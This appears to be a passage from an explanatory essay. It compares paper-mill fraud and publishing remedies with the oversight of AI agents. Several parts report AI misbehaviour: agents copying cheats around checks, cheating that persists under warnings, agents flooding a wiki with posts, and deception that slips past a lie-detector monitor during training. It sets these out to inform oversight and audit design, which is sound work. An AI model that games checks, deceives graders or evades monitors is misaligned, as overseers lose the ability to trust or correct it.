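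People who think the record is useful can answer that it supports some claims despite these gaps. Undetected fakes only add to the number in print, so a carefully confirmed count is a minimum. Journals correct known fakes slowly, regardless of how many others exist. If detected fakes are cruder than the rest, journals probably correct the others even more slowly. What investigators learned at Hindawi about unchecked guest editors also holds, no matter how many mills escaped notice elsewhere.

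This answer justifies using the record to warn about particular weaknesses, such as reliance on proxies or unidentified reviewers, but not to make numerical forecasts. The 1.5-year doubling time describes detected mill papers during one period, and there is no reason to expect AI errors to grow at the same rate. Nobody knows what share of fake papers passed peer review, so that figure can't be applied to AI either.

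AI developers don't have to rely on such extrapolation, because they can plant faults and count how many their checkers find. *To Err Is Human* (2025) applies this method to published AI papers. An AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, or about 4.4 per paper. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes planted by the researchers. Dividing 4.4 by 0.6 gives an estimate of about 7.3 real mistakes per paper, assuming real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. A publisher could test its reviewers with planted fakes too, but each one would take hours of volunteers' time.

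Records of AI misbehaviour in actual use have the same gaps as records of paper mills. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Until then, a count of incidents based on the company's own announcements would have missed the episode.

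## Which remedies worked in publishing, and which would work on AI?

When an AI company keeps an incident to itself, its competitors have to discover the same problem on their own. Publishers long had to do the same with paper mills, and most of their remedies date from the past few years. The evidence for these remedies mostly measures effort, such as how many manuscripts a publisher screened or how many authors a ministry punished. It is much harder to tell whether fewer fake papers were published, because nobody knows how many there were before.

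### Screening and shared intelligence

STM, the publishers' trade association, launched its Integrity Hub in 2022. One of the Hub's tools looks for manuscripts submitted to two journals at once. Journals expect authors to try one at a time, but a publisher normally can't see what its competitors have received. In May 2024, 12 publishers were using the tool to screen 35,000 manuscripts a month, and about 1% were flagged as duplicates, according to Elsevier's *A community-driven boost for research integrity*. Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, reports that PLOS received 209 notifications in four and a half months, which its staff had to investigate to remove false positives. Impatient authors also send duplicates, so a match doesn't prove a mill was involved.

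The tool becomes more useful as more publishers join. Suppose members receive a share *s* of all manuscripts, and a mill picks two publishers at random for the same paper. The tool can find the duplicate only if both are members, which has probability *s*². If members receive half of all manuscripts, it can find a quarter of the duplicates, and if they receive 90%, it can find 81%. A mill that knew which publishers were members could avoid them, and fewer of its duplicates would be found. The Hub had 49 member organisations by January 2026, according to STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), out of thousands of publishers worldwide.

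Across all its tools, the Hub flags about 0.8% of manuscripts as suspected mill products. STM (2026) got its figures from the publishers, and they cover suspected rather than confirmed fakes. If 2% of submissions came from mills, in line with Day's estimate for published papers, the Hub would catch at most 40% of them, even if every flag were right.

The Hub also covers only part of the literature. It screens about 1.5 million manuscripts a year, while Elsevier and Springer Nature alone received 7.3 million submissions in 2025. Publishers screen many other manuscripts with their own systems, and some now employ more than 100 people on research integrity. One publisher set up a unit in 2021 to look for networks of suspicious submissions across its journals. Its investigators share their findings with the staff who build its detection tools, so each case can improve the screening of later submissions.

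AI laboratories could share incidents in a similar way. A report would describe the task, the check and how the agent got around it, so that another laboratory could give its own models the same task. In one respect this should work better than sharing suspicions about manuscripts, because a mistaken report would waste only the time another laboratory spent running a test. A false flag on a manuscript can follow an honest author from journal to journal, which is one reason the Hub leaves each publisher to make its own decision.

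Companies have reasons to withhold detailed reports, which could embarrass them or reveal a customer's data. The reports could also spread the behaviour they describe. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats from a shared record even when those cheats were labelled as rejected. Laboratories would therefore need to keep the reports away from working agents and out of ordinary training data.

### Making it harder to submit

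Screening doesn't reduce the number of manuscripts that arrive, so some organisations have tried to discourage people from sending them. arXiv, which relies on volunteer moderators and doesn't conduct peer review, has gone further than most. In October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review articles, or surveys, summarise other people's research, and position papers argue for an opinion. AI can produce plausible papers of both kinds very quickly because neither needs an experiment. 404 Media reports that arXiv blamed AI for a flood of such papers and described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

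The survey rule spares arXiv's moderators but passes the work to reviewers at journals and conferences, who spend much longer on each paper and are already overloaded. It also delays honest surveys, which can go out of date quickly in a field like AI.

Since January 2026, arXiv has required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Jones, 2026). Previously, an email address at a university or research institute was enough. An endorsement is harder to fake than an email address, but a mill that bribes editors could presumably pay for one. The rule also means that a capable student without contacts has to persuade a stranger to vouch for them.

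Submissions kept growing after both rules took effect. Monthly submissions to arXiv passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). This doesn't prove that the rules failed, because the number might have been higher without them.

Quotas are another option. arXiv allows each author two new submissions a month, and some conferences also limit authors. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, argues that such limits mostly change whose names appear on a paper. At ICLR 2025, the busiest author appeared on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven, and the hundredth-ranked first author had three. Zhong suspects that under a strict quota, teams would drop a busy colleague's name and submit the paper anyway, though there is no direct evidence of this. A paper mill could avoid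 a quota even more easily, because each of its papers has different customers.

Some computer science venues now charge submission fees, as Tang and colleagues note. In theory, a fee discourages authors whose papers have little chance of acceptance. But a mill that paid $100 per submission and tried five journals would spend $500 on a five-author paper that might bring in $2,100 to $3,900, so it would still make money. An honest student in a poor country might not be able to pay even once. A fee works better against people who submit many papers that each have little chance of earning them anything.

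As a thought experiment, Tang and colleagues also examine a voluntary lottery, in which authors agree that the journal may reject their paper at random before review. This gives reviewers more time for the remaining papers. If every author takes part and the journal rejects a share *L*, the model multiplies the noise in review by (1 − *L*)<sup>*β*</sup>, where *β* measures how strongly noise depends on workload. With *β* set to 8, as in most of their examples, rejecting 10% of papers reduces noise by 57%. But the ICLR data discussed earlier imply a *β* of about 0.06, which would reduce noise by only 0.6% and hardly justifies discarding a tenth of the papers.

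Identity checks burden most honest authors less. More than 7,000 journals now collect ORCID identifiers, which distinguish researchers who share a name, and some publishers require institutional email addresses. Checking that each address matched the author's stated institution would have exposed the block of borrowed addresses at Hindawi. But it would not catch a mill's typical customer, a doctor with a real hospital address who bought the paper.

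A company that runs its own AI agents can limit their output directly. If a team has 20 hours a week for review and each change takes half an hour to read, it can allow its agents 40 changes a week, so that people have time to read everything before merging it. However, the team gives up some useful work, and a competitor without a limit may move faster. Agents could also meet a limit on the number of changes by making each one larger, so limiting the expected review time would be better.

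### Making work easier to check

Limits on volume don't make each piece of work easier to check. Authors can make checking faster by supplying more evidence, such as the raw data Seifert required. *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (Lumbard and Routledge, 2025) argues that journals should treat data sharing as a front-line defence against fraud. If authors publish their data with every paper, outsiders can look for invented numbers without asking for the files.

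But requiring authors to provide their data doesn't always make papers easier to check. The publisher MDPI (2022) complained that authors under suspicion often sent large numbers of poorly labelled files, many of which needed specialist software to open. It added that even original data can't always be trusted. A journal could deal with the first problem by specifying the format and refusing files its staff can't open.

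Preregistration requires researchers to record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data. Readers can then tell whether a result came from one planned test or was the best of a thousand. Preregistration offers less protection against the survey-mining papers described earlier because the data are already public, so an author can run a thousand tests in private and then register the one that worked.

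One publisher interviewed for STM's report faced a surge of papers based on public datasets. It introduced validation requirements and began rejecting papers before peer review if they didn't meet the requirements. STM doesn't describe these, but they could include repeating the test on a second dataset. In the earlier example, 1,000 tests produced 16 true findings and 49 false ones. If a second test again detected 80% of the true findings and passed 5% of the false ones, about 13 true findings and two or three false ones would remain. The share of wrong findings would fall from 75% to about 16%, provided authors didn't try several datasets and report only the one that agreed.

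Papers also take a long time to check because of how scientists write them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) points out that an author usually knows which evidence supports which claim and what each step assumes, but then turns this into continuous prose, so every reviewer has to work it out again. Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint", a diagram that lists the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows how they are connected, such as whether one supports, expands on or contradicts another.

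Suppose a paper claims that a drug protects brain cells, and its evidence depends on an antibody that detects a certain protein. A blueprint would list, as a separate item, the assumption that the antibody detects only that protein. An antibody specialist could check this assumption without reading the whole paper, and anyone could see which claims depend on it. Ma took the idea from Lean projects, where mathematicians divide a long proof into small pieces that different people can work on.

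The author prepares the blueprint once, but every reader can use it. If it takes the author ten hours and saves each reader two, it saves time overall from the sixth reader onwards. Many papers never get six careful readers, so blueprints are most useful for work that other people will build on.

Ma has built a prototype and acknowledges that dividing up an argument takes expert judgement. Fraud is a more serious problem, because a mill could ask an AI for a blueprint as easily as for a paper, and a blueprint can refer to an experiment that never happened. Blueprints would help a reviewer find a gap in an honest argument, but somebody would still have to check the evidence to catch fraud.

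Developers can similarly require an AI agent to deliver evidence with its work, such as a log of its actions, tests that anyone can rerun or, for some tasks, a proof that Lean can check. A log is stronger evidence than a mill's spreadsheet if the system running the agent records it and the agent can't edit it. Tests the agent writes are weaker evidence, because an agent that misunderstood the task will probably test for the wrong thing. It helps if someone else writes the tests before the agent starts. An agent that works for days will still produce a log too long to read in full, so overseers have to choose which parts to examine.

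### Random audits and deterrence

An auditor who checks a small random sample can discourage cheating in all the work, provided the penalty is large enough. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance that somebody catches and punishes the cheat, and *F* the penalty. On average, cheating pays unless

*p* × *F* > *g*.

The chance *p* depends on whether an audit takes place, whether it exposes the fraud, and whether anyone then imposes the penalty. AcademicJobs' *China's Bold Move Against Research Misconduct* reports that China's health authorities plan to audit more than 5% of papers each year, though a job-advertising site is a weak source for government policy. Suppose they audit 5% of papers, an audit exposes 80% of fakes, and hospitals punish half the authors caught. Then *p* is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2%, and the penalty must exceed 50 times the gain to deter fraud. If hospitals punished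 every author caught, it would only need to exceed 25 times the gain. Consistent punishment would deter as much as doubling the number of audits, probably for less money.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI-written text. Examples include references to nonexistent papers and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the ban, arXiv may require their work to pass peer review before accepting it. CERN Courier (2026) reports that this restriction typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

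Reese Richardson, who led the study of fraud networks, doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of offending papers are likely to appear each year, and that staff would have to judge every case and respond to appeals. If arXiv punished only a few of the people it caught, others would have little reason to stop.

The calculation is more favourable to arXiv than he suggests, because authors gain little by not checking their references. Suppose checking takes two hours, and an author would give up 200 hours of work to avoid a year's ban. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of punishment is above 1%. Someone who buys a paper to win a promotion has much more to gain, so the same ban would deter them less. The threat also works only on authors who know about it and care about posting on arXiv again.

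Organisers hesitate to use harsh penalties, which can make punishment less likely. Zhong reports that CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers in 2025 because their authors had neglected their duties as reviewers. Most had abandoned their reviews, which is easy to prove. Lazy reviews are much more common but harder to prove. Zhong therefore recommends smaller penalties that organisers could apply more often.

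These penalties deter a mill's client, who has a name and a career to lose, but the mill can move on to the next customer. An AI model has no career to lose, and a threatened penalty affects it only to the extent that training has shaped its response. For example, Kouremetis's warnings reduced cheating, but some models cheated more under stricter instructions.

A similar calculation applies to the scores during training, however. Suppose an agent can solve 30% of its tasks honestly and scores 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If it cheats, it scores 1 when the monitor misses the cheat and −*F* when the monitor catches it. With a 10% chance of detection, cheating scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1*F*, so training favours honest work only if *F* is greater than 6. With a 50% chance, any *F* above 0.4 is enough. But cheats that the monitor never catches still score 1 whatever the penalty,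 so a large penalty may steer the model towards those.

Auditing a model's work once it is in use shows the developer how often it fails, but doesn't deter it. If a developer checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no serious faults, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs have them, because if 1% did, a sample that size would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). This estimate holds only if the auditors can recognise the faults and the model can't identify which outputs they will check.

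### Triage with a lie detector

Random audits are a poor way to find rare faults because most of the effort goes into checking sound work. Triage instead sends the most suspicious work to the best reviewers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested triage on AI models at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to prevent training from rewarding lies that fool the grader, but having an expert check every answer would cost too much.

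The team built a lie detector by fitting a simple statistical classifier to a model's internal activity on answers already labelled truthful or deceptive. When rating new answers for training, they sent those the detector flagged to an expensive, more reliable grader, and the rest to a cheap one that lies could fool. They used the detector only for this sorting, which gives the model less incentive to learn to evade it.

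Undetected deception was less common in larger models. When the detector was set to flag 99% of the deceptive answers in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. This trend is encouraging because overseers need methods that don't weaken as models grow. But 14% is still high for a detector that caught nearly all the deceptive answers in the training data, and training may have favoured the kinds of deception it missed.

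The savings depend on how many honest answers the detector flags. A detector trained on one collection of lies often flagged far more honest answers when tested on another. The table shows the false-alarm rates when the detector caught 90% of lies. The last column applies those rates to 10,000 answers, assuming 5% are deceptive.

| Model and detector | Honest answers flagged | Answers sent to the expensive grader |
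|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on matching data | 0.3% | about 480 |
| Llama, trained on other data (worst case) | 14% | about 1,780 |
| Qwen, trained on matching data | 1.9% | about 630 |
| Qwen, trained on other data (worst case) | 67% | about 6,800 |

In the last row, the expensive grader has to check more than two-thirds of the answers, so the detector saves little. It is also hardest to get matching training data where overseers need it most, because they would first have to know which answers were lies. Journals would face the same difficulty if they applied a classifier trained on fake cancer papers to another field.

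Hollinsworth and colleagues call their test somewhat contrived. Each lie contradicted something in the conversation, so a monitor that only read the text could have spotted it more easily. They also didn't test reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They recommend that developers first collect varied and representative examples of deception, because a detector is only practical if it raises few false alarms.

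### Changing the rewards

Hospital doctors who need papers for promotion will have a reason to buy them even if audits are good. China has tried to punish buyers more severely and, more cautiously, to make publications matter less.

In November 2026, China's National Health Commission published its sixth list of punishments for dealings with paper mills, covering 12 cases. In nine of them, at least one author is barred from government-funded research for ten years. One doctor had bought a paper about breast cancer that was published in 2017. The doctor's hospital reclaimed the prize money the paper had earned and barred the doctor from promotion for six years. Two of the 12 papers were never published, but their lead authors received five-year research bans for buying data.

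Such penalties could ruin a career, but they come slowly. For the ten published papers, the median time from publication to the commission's notice was just over four years, and the longest was nine. Twelve cases are also few compared with the thousands of retractions, although hospitals may punish people without the commission announcing it. If buyers think they are very unlikely to be punished, even a ten-year ban may not deter them.

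The science ministry has tried to raise that chance. China Daily reports that the ministry plans to lead continuous monitoring of misconduct in retracted papers, with closer oversight of institutions where it is frequent. Officials told National Business Daily in September 2026 that a database of serious offenders is now used in decisions on grants and awards, and that the authorities also punish businesses and online shops selling papers. Punishing sellers matters because a mill can keep selling to others after one buyer is penalized.

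New rules also threaten institutions that conceal misconduct. Alicia Hennig, a researcher at a Swedish policy institute, is sceptical, noting in Times Higher Education's *Crackdown on Chinese research misconduct ‘not a game changer’* (2026) that the Chinese government has been trying to regulate misconduct since 2006. Universities damage their reputations when they punish their researchers, and the pressure to publish remains. She suggests that the government may face the same conflict if punishing universities would harm China's scientific standing.

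Efforts to reduce that pressure have been more modest. The ministry is testing new ways of evaluating researchers at 123 universities and institutes. China Daily (2026) reports that some universities no longer rely exclusively on publication metrics, and that for projects funded by the national science foundation since 2025, at least 20% of representative papers must appear in Chinese journals. This requirement changes where researchers publish but doesn't obviously reduce their need for papers. The 123 pilots are more promising. Researchers could test them by comparing the rate of mill papers at these institutions with the rate at similar ones elsewhere, but retractions take about two years on average, so a useful comparison will have to wait.

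Developers can change what earns an AI model a high score much faster than a government can reform promotion in thousands of hospitals. But people who use AI have incentives too. A company that judges programmers by how many changes they merge gives them a reason to approve AI-written code without reading it. It could also judge them by how often their merged changes later need repair.

### Who pays the checker?

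Most of these remedies require unpaid reviewers to do more work. Zhong proposes a points system that would let machine-learning researchers earn points at one conference and spend them at another. A standard review would earn one point and an emergency review two, with a bonus of three for outstanding work. Researchers could spend five points to decline a reviewing assignment, 100 for free conference registration, or 50 to get an extra expert review of a disputed paper, with those 50 points going to the expert.

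Points would reward reviewers for their time, but they could also become another proxy, because reviewers who earned points for each completed review would have a reason to let AI write their reviews. ICML 2026 found that roughly 1% of its reviews broke a ban on AI-written reviews, and rejected about 2% of submissions because of these violations. Zhong expects the detection method, which relies on hidden watermarks, to become less effective as reviewers learn about it. The bonus for outstanding reviews would help only if someone had time to judge which reviews were outstanding.

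AI companies can afford to pay for checks, but an auditor who wants next year's contract may hesitate to report a serious problem. Governments are beginning to rely on audits anyway. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, by which time the companies will probably have replaced today's models.

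A federal commitment has an earlier deadline. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before anyone has settled those standards.

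A regulator could make the auditors more independent by assigning them to companies and paying them from a fee that all developers share. The auditors would also need to choose which logs and incidents to examine, because a company that picks the sample can leave out its worst cases. Penalties for failing an audit could then work as they do for a mill's clients. They could deter the company that trains a model, which has money and a reputation to lose, even though they would not deter the model itself.
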